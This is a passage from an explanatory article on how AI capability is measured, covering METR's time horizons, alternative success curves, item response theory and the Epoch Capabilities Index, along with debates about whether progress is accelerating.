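A horizon measures the length of tasks in hours of human work, not how long a system can usefully work without supervision. A system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours much sooner, or it may run for days and fail. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less.

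METR warns against delegating every task below the horizon, and this applies to the system with a 12-hour horizon too. That system fails at nearly one in five one-hour tasks. A user who needs 98% reliability would have to limit it to tasks of about a minute, if the curve can be trusted that far from 50%. The system would also complete about 30% of 48-hour tasks, so the horizon is not an upper limit on what it can do.

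A system with twice the horizon cannot necessarily take over twice as much work. METR points out that even if a better system needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. Working out how much time a system saves requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves, none of which a horizon measures.

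At task lengths where a model succeeds half the time, a second attempt at a failed task can have much less than an even chance of solving it, because the model may fail some tasks every time. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chances were even on the mixed third, allowing a second attempt would raise the share of tasks solved from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if its chances were even on every task. A second attempt also helps only if someone can tell that the first one failed.

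Much of the public has read the horizon as a forecast about jobs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company bosses have radically changed strategy on the idea that AI might replace whole departments, but notes that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. Horizons can also be far shorter outside software. METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

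A subtler mistake is to read the curve as showing how the risk of failure changes during a single task. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that the early data fitted a constant risk of failure for each hour the task would take a human. After later analyses fitted other curves, he concluded in 2026 that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on different tasks cannot show how the risk changes within one task, because the tasks differ in more than length.

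For example, suppose that a system has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work on half the tasks of every length, and a 30% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is then 60% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 38% on three-hour tasks. The risk of failure is constant within each task, but if these averages are read as the history of a single task, it appears to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third. This happens because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half. To find out whether the risk really falls as a system works through a task, an evaluator would have to examine individual runs, for instance by recording the step at which each one went wrong.

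## Checking whether the curve has the right shape

The fit always produces a horizon, even if a system's log-odds of success do not fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Its two parameters describe everything from three-second questions to day-long projects, so results at one end of the range can move the curve at the other. An evaluator can check the curve's shape by fitting other curves to the same results and testing each on tasks left out of the fit.

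### Odd failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks. For system A in the worked example, it predicts 99.4% success on one-minute tasks and 99.97% on three-second ones. Real systems are less reliable than this and occasionally fail at trivial tasks.

Suppose the evaluator adds 20 one-minute tasks to the 100-task test. If A solves all 20, its curve hardly changes. If A fails two of them, its 50% horizon rises from 2 hours to about 2.5, and its 80% horizon falls from 32 minutes to 25, even though its results on the original 100 tasks are unchanged. The two failures lower the curve at the easy end, which makes it flatter. The flatter curve is higher at the hard end because only five 16-hour tasks constrain it there.

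When Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, removed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A quarter of the original estimate therefore depended on failures at tasks of a few minutes, which have little to do with day-long work. The same change did not substantially lower any other system's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 was closest to the top of the test's range, where there were few results to keep the curve from flattening.

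### The regularization mistake

METR's published curves were also too flat for a second reason, the penalty on the slope that it removed in March 2026. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, the software maximised:

10 × log-likelihood − slope²

This penalty pulled every slope towards zero. There was no good reason to favour flatter curves, since a system with a slope of zero would do equally well on three-second questions and day-long projects. Penalties like this are common in machine learning because they stop a curve from fitting noise in the data.

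METR corrected the mistake on 3 March by raising the value from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible. The correction had the least effect on the 50% horizons of systems in the middle of the test's range. For earlier systems, it affected the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

The error of up to 20% in recent systems' 50% horizons is small compared with the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, but the interval doesn't account for this kind of error. METR calculates the interval by resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time, so the software repeated the same mistake in every resample.

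### Eleven other curves

After the correction, Barry fitted eleven alternatives to see how much the choice of curve mattered.

One of them gives all systems the same slope. Barry arrived at it by having the penalty pull slopes towards their average, since a slope far from the average could be due to noise. Pulling them towards zero made little sense. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as he strengthened the pull, so he took it to the limit, where all systems share a single slope.

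Another alternative caps reliability by multiplying the logistic curve's prediction by 0.995, so every system has at least a 1-in-200 chance of failing any task. Barry took the rough size of the cap from research on people, who fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With the cap, a single failure can lower the log-likelihood by at most 5.3, however easy the task. A more elaborate version also lets a system's success probability on each task differ somewhat from the curve, which makes failing the same task every time less improbable under the model.

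The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with

success probability = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

and approaches 100% much more slowly. A Cauchy curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as system A predicts 94% success on one-minute tasks, so two failures in 20 would be nothing unusual. The price is an absurd prediction for high reliability, because the same curve has a 99% horizon of less than a billionth of a second.

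With least squares, the evaluator keeps the logistic curve but scores the fit by adding up the squared differences between predicted and observed success rates. The squared error is about 0.01 both when a system solves 90% of some tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% and when it solves 60% where the curve predicts 50%. Maximum likelihood penalizes the first miss about 18 times as heavily as the second. With least squares, the two odd failures in the example change each of A's horizons by at most a minute. Barry also tried least squares with the Cauchy curve.

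Four of the alternatives are non-parametric, so they do not assume a formula for the whole curve. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Local regression fits a separate line around each point, using the nearest half of the data. A monotone spline joins smooth pieces into a curve that never rises with task length, and isotonic regression requires only that the curve never rises. These methods can follow bends that a two-parameter curve cannot, but they need many tasks near the horizon.

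The last alternative, the Weibull curve, comes from survival analysis and treats a failure as a death. It has a theoretical basis, explained below.

For recent systems, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve. The next table shows its horizons under four of the curves, derived from figures that METR published after correcting for errors in the human times.

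| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Common slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

Estimates from the reasonable alternative curves generally stayed within the existing confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than the choice of curve. That is fair for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is less certain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. His 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Barry had built a similar model, and his 80% horizons for leading systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that the two models disagreed partly because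 Moss had treated guessed human times the same way as measured ones.

### Testing the curves on unseen task families

A curve with more parameters can fit the observed results better simply by fitting their noise, so a fairer test is to predict results not used in the fit. Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to a system's results on all the other families, and predicted the system's success on the missing one. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the curves could have been fitted to near-copies of the missing task. He scored the predictions by squared error and by log-likelihood, and the common slope did best on both.

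This result differs from the earlier example, where a common slope gave systems A and B badly wrong horizons, because A and B have very different slopes and the example uses their true success rates. An evaluator has to estimate real slopes from a couple of hundred tasks, and the noise in those estimates can be larger than the real differences between systems. A common slope is slightly wrong for every system but much less affected by that noise. Because the test averages over many systems, it can't rule out that one unusually erratic system needs its own slope.

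Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 systems, dividing the 79 task families into five groups and leaving out one group at a time. The common slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Some of these measures score the horizon directly. For a 50% horizon, the score counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one. Separate slopes did better only on the 50% horizon score with every task weighted equally. Replacing the straight line with a bent one, with the same bend for all systems, improved the predictions further.

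The common slope's better predictions matter in practice because it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon about 30% shorter than the standard method does. But local regression, the Weibull curve, the ceiling, the standard logistic curve and the logistic curve with the mistaken penalty all predicted about equally well. An evaluator who relied on this test alone might have missed that mistake, which changed horizons by 20%.

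### A constant risk of failure

Most of these curves are convenient shapes with no account of why long tasks are harder. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered one. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that an error at any step ruins the whole, and that the system is equally likely to make such an error in every minute's worth of human work. If the chance of getting through one minute's worth is q, the chance of getting through t minutes' worth is q multiplied by itself t times, or qᵗ. Let h be the human time at which this chance has fallen to one half. Then q is 0.5^(1/h), and:

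success probability = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the law of radioactive decay, and h is the system's half-life, measured in the time a human would take on the task rather than the time the system takes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day project.

To find the 80% horizon, set 0.5^(t/h) equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

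t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

The 80% horizon is therefore always about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

The curve has only one parameter, so these ratios are fixed and can be tested against data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six systems and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic ones. He preferred the exponential because it was simpler, but he had not formally compared the fits.

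Later systems fit the theory less well. The ratio was about 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.10 for Opus 4.6, so both did worse on short tasks, relative to long ones, than they would under a constant risk of failure. Odd failures on easy tasks may partly explain this, since they lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. In Barry's edited version of Opus 4.6's results, the ratio was more than 0.2.

People's results fit the theory even less well. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and at more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. If their risk of failure were constant throughout a task, they would succeed at only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that makes the gap look smaller.) Ord suggested that people may be better than AI systems at repairing their own mistakes.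 He also noted that the results pool people of different abilities, which would make the success rate decline slowly even if each person's risk were constant.

### Weibull curves and long tasks

The Weibull curve adds a second parameter, k, to Ord's equation:

success probability = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-risk curve. If k is below 1, success falls faster before the 50% horizon and more slowly after it. The 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, or 15% of it when k is 0.6.

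Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every system, with most values near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord acknowledged in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this counted against his earlier theory. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, but k was significantly below 1 for every system.

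The next table compares the curves for a system with a 50% horizon of 2 hours. With a slope of 0.73, the logistic curve has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve, about 18 minutes.

| Human time | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 18% |
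| 64 hours | almost 0 | 0.4% | 7% |

For tasks that take between 15 minutes and 2 hours, it would take a very large test to distinguish the Weibull curve from the logistic curve. But for 64-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts about 18 times as many successes. If a system attempted 100 of these longer tasks, we would expect it to complete seven under the logistic curve and probably none under the Weibull.

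The curves also give different estimates at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under Hamilton's Weibull fits as under the logistic fits. The logistic curve fitted the data slightly better overall, but Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He concluded more cautiously that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve with k below 1 even if each task has a constant risk of failure, so a k below 1 does not establish that a system becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a logistic curve could come entirely from such constant-risk tasks exactly when its slope is 1 or less, which means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. That was true of 19 of the 20 systems the paper examined in METR's current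 data.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task with the same hourly risk. The share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should then equal the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. For nine of the ten leading systems, the share was higher, which would suggest that the risk rises during a task. But this result held for none of the ten when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

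Even a solid result of this kind would depend on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. The same paper tested a version of this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times each. Each step in a chain used the previous answer. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they made up the whole chain, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Longer tasks can therefore be harder from the start, and a success curve cannot distinguish this from a risk that builds up along the way.

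### How to check a fit

An evaluator should first plot success rates for groups of tasks of similar length next to the fitted curve. The improved version of system A from the previous section solved 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, with 30 tasks of each length. The best-fitting curve predicts 84%, 62% and 34% and puts the 50% horizon at 4.9 hours, but the plot would show that the system solved only half of the 2-hour tasks.

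A 50% success rate on the 30 tasks in the group would not prove the curve wrong, because the margin of error is about 18 percentage points and the true rate could still be 62%. Running the system again on the same tasks would shrink the error bars without adding much information, because its runs at one task usually end the same way.

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) describes a similar case in METR's original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. On the plot, the horizon looks closer to two hours, but only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, too few to tell which estimate is better.

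A misfit is more convincing when it recurs across systems. When Nguyen and Fithian grouped tasks into bands that each spanned a factor of four in human time, the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes appeared in the results of six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Allowing for this flat region moved some of the horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The horizons of the strongest systems, which lie well beyond the flat region, changed little.

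The next step is to fit several curves and test each on whole families left out of the fit. If one clearly predicts better, the evaluator should use it. If several do equally well, the evaluator should report the range of horizons they give. METR has kept the standard logistic curve for its headline figures, partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand (METR, 2026). Reproducing its results also takes about 300,000 separate fits, mostly for the confidence intervals, so a slower method would add a lot of computing time.

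Neither check works beyond the longest tasks, where there are no results to plot or leave out. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A logistic curve with a downward slope always reaches 50% somewhere, so it gives a horizon even if the system passes most of the longest tasks. By contrast, when Barry added random errors to the human times, his local regression for Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50% and so gave no horizon. That is more informative than a precise figure that comes entirely from the logistic equation. Nguyen and Fithian add that if evaluators build longer tasks, difficulty may again rise unusually slowly or quickly with human time. They argue that checks on a straight-line model would miss such a change, but a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human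 time would show it.

A 2026 parody shows that the equation can be fitted even to a spreadsheet program's results. It treated Microsoft Excel as the AI system and gave it 23 calculation tasks, measuring difficulty by how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a simple calculator. Excel completed 19. METR's procedure gave it an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, more than twice that of the best AI system on METR's chart, and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. The confidence interval for the 80% horizon ran from 18 seconds to infinity.

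Excel's 50% horizon of 54 working weeks depended mainly on two simulations that nobody would do by hand. The author guessed that one of them, which would involve months of rolling dice, would take a person 115,000 minutes, or about 48 working weeks. Without the two simulations, the horizon would have been 3.8 working weeks, and adding a third would have made it 436.

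## Estimating difficulty from the AI systems' own results

The time a task takes a person is sometimes a poor measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from the systems' test results, since a task that only the strongest systems solve must be hard for AI, however long it takes a person. But evaluators judge which systems are strongest by which tasks they solve, so each estimate depends on the other. Item response theory handles this circularity by estimating task difficulty and system ability together.

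### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Suppose that three new invented systems, C, D and E, each attempt three tasks many times.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| D | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| E | 95% | 88% | 50% |

In log-odds, C's results are 1, 0 and −2. D's are 2, 1 and −1, and E's are 3, 2 and 0. D is one unit better than C on every task, and E is one unit better than D. Six numbers are therefore enough to reproduce all nine percentages: abilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the systems, and difficulties of −1, 0 and 2 for the tasks. The equation is Rasch's, also called the one-parameter model:

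log-odds of success = ability of the system − difficulty of the task

With real results, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the results most probable. This works even if some systems haven't attempted every task. If E had never tried Task 1, its results on the other two tasks would still give it an ability of 2. C's and D's results would give Task 1 a difficulty of −1, so E's predicted success rate on Task 1 would be 95%.

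The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties. The scale has no natural unit either, because the evaluator could double all six numbers and halve the bracket and get the same predictions. The evaluator has to choose both by convention, for example fixing the zero by setting the average difficulty to zero.

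The two-parameter model gives each task a second number, its discrimination:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

A task's discrimination is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. If discrimination is 2, a system one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a system one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If it is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Very low discrimination can be a sign of a bad task, such as one with instructions so ambiguous that success is largely luck.

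These models need a lot of data. For 26 systems and 228 tasks, the one-parameter model has 253 numbers to estimate and the two-parameter model has 480. METR's standard method has only 52 numbers to estimate, a horizon and a slope for each system, because it bases each task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans.

Neither model can describe systems A and B from the main example. A is 1.35 units ahead of B on the 15-minute tasks, level with it on the 2-hour tasks and 1.35 units behind on the 16-hour tasks. In the one-parameter model, the gap between two systems is the same on every task. In the two-parameter model, the gap can grow or shrink, but it can't change direction unless some task has a negative discrimination, meaning that stronger systems do worse on it. METR's separate slopes allow two systems' curves to cross.

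If every system fails a task, the results show only that the task is harder than any the systems can do, and the difficulty that best fits the results is infinite. To get a finite estimate, the evaluator needs other information about the task, such as how long it takes a human.

### Combining human time with the results

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data uses both kinds of information. In their fullest model, each task has a latent difficulty made up of three parts:

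difficulty = f(log₂ of human time) + family effect + task effect

log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

The function f can be nonlinear but never decreases, and all systems share the same f and slope. The family effect, which replaces METR's 1/√n weights, makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier than expected from their human times. The task effect is the difference that remains for each task. Both effects average zero, and their typical size can vary with task length. Repeated runs at a task tend to agree, and the model allows for this. To fix the scale, f must equal the logarithm of human time at the shortest and longest tasks.

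A task that no AI system solves still gets a finite difficulty, because its human time provides a first guess and the failures push the estimate upwards. The fit alternates between using the current f to estimate the difficulties and abilities and using those estimates to improve f. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a simpler model with the bent function but no family or task effects.

They compared both models with the common-slope logistic curve by using each to predict results on task families left out of the fit. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best average score for predicting the true probability. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the result, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose a system solves 80% of a group of tasks. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 on each success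 and 0.64 on each failure, for an average of 0.16. Predictions of 60% and 100% both average 0.20.

The log score is the negative log-likelihood, so a single failure after a prediction of 100% makes it infinite. The other two scores, described earlier, grade 50% and 80% horizons directly. The Brier score is twice the average of such horizon scores over all success levels from 0 to 100%.

Nguyen and Fithian calculated each of the four scores with three sets of weights: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family, and METR's compromise between them. Both of their models beat the common-slope curve on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new models comes from the pooled results.

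### The flat stretch

The improvement comes mostly from the region between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. Increases in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold, so they have the same height on METR's chart, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the difference could be. Suppose that a doubling of human time usually lowers a system's log-odds of success by 0.6, so that a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) lowers them by 2.0. In the flat stretch, suppose that a tenfold increase lowers them by only 0.3. A system with a 3-minute horizon would then already solve 43% of 30-minute tasks, and a gain of 0.3 in log-odds would raise its horizon to 30 minutes. Reaching 5 hours would take a further gain of 2.0, nearly seven times as much.

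Part of the explanation may be that people spend time reading instructions and submitting answers, which lengthens short tasks for them without necessarily making the tasks harder for an AI system.

Outside this stretch, human time is a good guide to difficulty on METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian judge this by plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the log of its human time, both measured in standard deviations. A slope of 0.71 means that human time accounts for about half of the variation in difficulty (0.71² ≈ 0.5), and a steeper slope means that it accounts for more. They cite two cases where the connection was weak, METR's own test of video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases a single scale of difficulty might still work, but the evaluator would need something other than human time to predict a task's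 difficulty.

### What METR's horizons measure

Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates each system's ability on a scale without natural units. When they shifted and rescaled these estimates to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, ability accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the log horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which allow for the flat stretch, were visibly further from METR's.

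An R² this high is not very surprising, because both sets of numbers rise steeply from the oldest systems to the newest. The comparison with Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons is more informative, and suggests that METR's method measures ability well even where it measures time horizons poorly. Nguyen and Fithian think this happens because a system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, while the flat stretch covers only some of them. A straight line fits the whole suite closely enough to give the right abilities, but it assigns the wrong number of minutes to abilities in the flat stretch.

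Errors in the human times assigned to 10-minute tasks are a good reason to doubt that a particular system's horizon is really 10 minutes, but a much weaker reason to doubt METR's ranking of the systems or the approximate shape of its trend. Where the line is clearly wrong, Nguyen and Fithian would call the number an ability rather than a time horizon. The two measures could also diverge if there is a long flat or steep stretch among future, longer tasks.

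### Typical tasks and average success

Even outside the flat stretch, tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Moss estimated this spread using a statistical model that gave much shorter 80% horizons than METR's. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

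Moss pointed out that this gives "80% success" two possible meanings. It could be the chance of success on a typical task (one of average difficulty for its length) or the average success rate over all tasks of that length, which he called marginal. The two agree at 50% but can differ widely at 80%.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of completing a typical 2-hour task, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 1. At every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks an eighth as long.

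| Human time | Easy third | Typical third | Hard third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 46 minutes | 99% | 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 17 minutes | 99.7% | 94% | 46% | 80% |

The 80% horizon is 46 minutes for a typical task, but only 17 minutes when measured by the average success rate across tasks. At 46 minutes, hard tasks lower the average far more than easy tasks can raise it, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The 2-hour row resembles the split into thirds that METR found for GPT-5.

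Moss at first described METR's published figures as horizons for typical tasks. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, replied that they were closer to the average. METR fits its curve to every run at every task of a given length, so the data already include the hard tasks, and METR does not identify which tasks are typical. Barry agreed and added that the spread in difficulty should show up in the shape of the fitted curve.

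The invented system's log-odds fall by 1 per doubling on any single task, but they fall by only about 0.5 per doubling along a logistic curve drawn through its averages at 17 minutes and at 2 hours. An evaluator who fitted that curve would get an 80% horizon of 17 minutes without estimating the spread.

Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figures typical, but he doubted that they were exactly averages, because his own method has to average over the spread explicitly. His doubt is reasonable, since the average of several logistic curves is not a logistic curve. The difference is probably small near a 50% success rate and larger at high success rates.

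All three agreed that the average is the right measure for someone who picks a task of a given length at random, but they still disagree about the numbers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an average horizon of 0.8 minutes and a horizon for typical tasks of about 21 minutes. Barry used the same definition of the average but got much longer horizons. A wider spread in difficulty shortens the average horizon, and errors in the human times make the spread look wider than it is. Moss expected modelling those errors to bring his two figures closer together.

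### Rating what a task demands

An evaluator can also narrow the spread by finding out which tasks are unusually hard for their length. Kwa expected accounting for more causes of difficulty to make the success curves steeper and the 80% horizons longer. Accounting for these causes would also help with new tasks, whose latent difficulty is unknown until some system has tried them.

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, took this approach with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). A language model rates each question on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level. The scales cover demands such as attention, logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, as well as features such as how unusual the question is. The researchers then test a system and work out the level on each scale at which it has an even chance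 of success, which gives a profile of 18 abilities instead of one.

The researchers trained a second program on the ratings and the system's past results to predict whether the system would succeed on an unseen question. On unfamiliar benchmarks, these predictions were better than predictions based on the wording of the questions. A profile could also describe systems A and B if the long tasks depended on a skill in which B was stronger and the short tasks depended on one in which A was stronger.

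The ratings also have weaknesses. Most of the original questions were short, and rating a short question is much easier than foreseeing everything that could go wrong in a day-long programming job. The rater is a language model, and it may underrate the demands of a question it misinterprets. An evaluator can check for this by having people rate a sample of the tasks.

### Joining many benchmarks

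Item response theory can also treat a whole benchmark as one item. A benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early systems score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Systems released years apart may therefore have no useful benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covered 41 benchmarks by mid-2026.

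The equation has the same form as the two-parameter model, with a benchmark score in place of a success rate. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each system, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. If one group of systems has been tested on an old benchmark A and a newer benchmark B, and another group on B and an even newer benchmark C, the overlaps put all three benchmarks on the same scale.

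Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how it fixed the zero and the unit: Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Here are some of the scores that Epoch AI published before the releases of autumn 2026:

| System | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
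| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the best ECI score rose by about 36 points in just over three years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty intervals because their scores are fixed by definition. Systems close to GPT-5 have narrow intervals, partly because the scale is fixed at GPT-5's score. GPT-5.1's interval is 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a new version of the method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems.

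The ECI can use far more data than METR's method because it doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. But nobody can tell from an ECI score of 155 what a system can do, whereas a horizon of 12 hours at least refers to a recognisable kind of task. METR now reports a second measure, MCI, alongside its time horizons. MCI has its own modelling method, which Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix.

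### What a point is worth

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that equal steps on such scales need not be equal gains in capability. He compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps.

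The small table of C, D and E shows that he is right about the mathematics. Their abilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced. An evaluator could instead raise e to the power of each ability and each difficulty, and write the equation as:

odds of success = ability / difficulty

The abilities would become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the predictions would be the same. But the gap between D and E would be 2.7 times the gap between C and D. No test result could show which spacing is correct.

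In the one-parameter model only, each unit on the original scale multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2.7. On the ECI, the effect of a point depends on the benchmark's slope. The constant multiplier is useful for prediction, but it doesn't mean that each unit is worth the same amount of money or takes the same amount of research.

METR's horizons offer a partial test because they come from a different method. In METR's original measurements, the horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ECI 141.8), about 110 minutes for o3 (ECI 147.1), 137 minutes for GPT-5 (ECI 150) and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI 150.0). The horizon doubled about once for every 6 ECI points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, and about once for every 9 points from o3 to GPT-5. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled with no change in the ECI. Noise could explain most of this mismatch, because the 95%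 interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon includes GPT-5's, so the support for Lewis is weaker than it looks.

Lewis also argues that METR's measured horizon is roughly an exponential function of a system's total score on the task suite. Nguyen and Fithian's R² of 0.996 is consistent with this. In the one-parameter model, a system's estimated ability depends only on its total score if every system attempts the same tasks equally often. The logarithm of METR's horizon closely tracks that ability. A horizon in hours can therefore have the same problem with units as an abstract index, as the flat stretch shows.

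The objection matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed this threshold. The published evidence is a METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

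Suppose the index rose by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second. On another scale that fits the benchmark results equally well, the later points might count for half as much, and the acceleration would disappear. So the index alone can't establish that the pace of progress doubled regardless of scale. According to Cotra, METR's investigators also relied on other evidence, but most of it is redacted, so outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

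A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. The best systems have almost the same score just before and just after the change, so any smooth change of scale stretches both sides almost equally and the bend remains. Epoch AI reports that the ECI of the best systems has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on a fourth measure.

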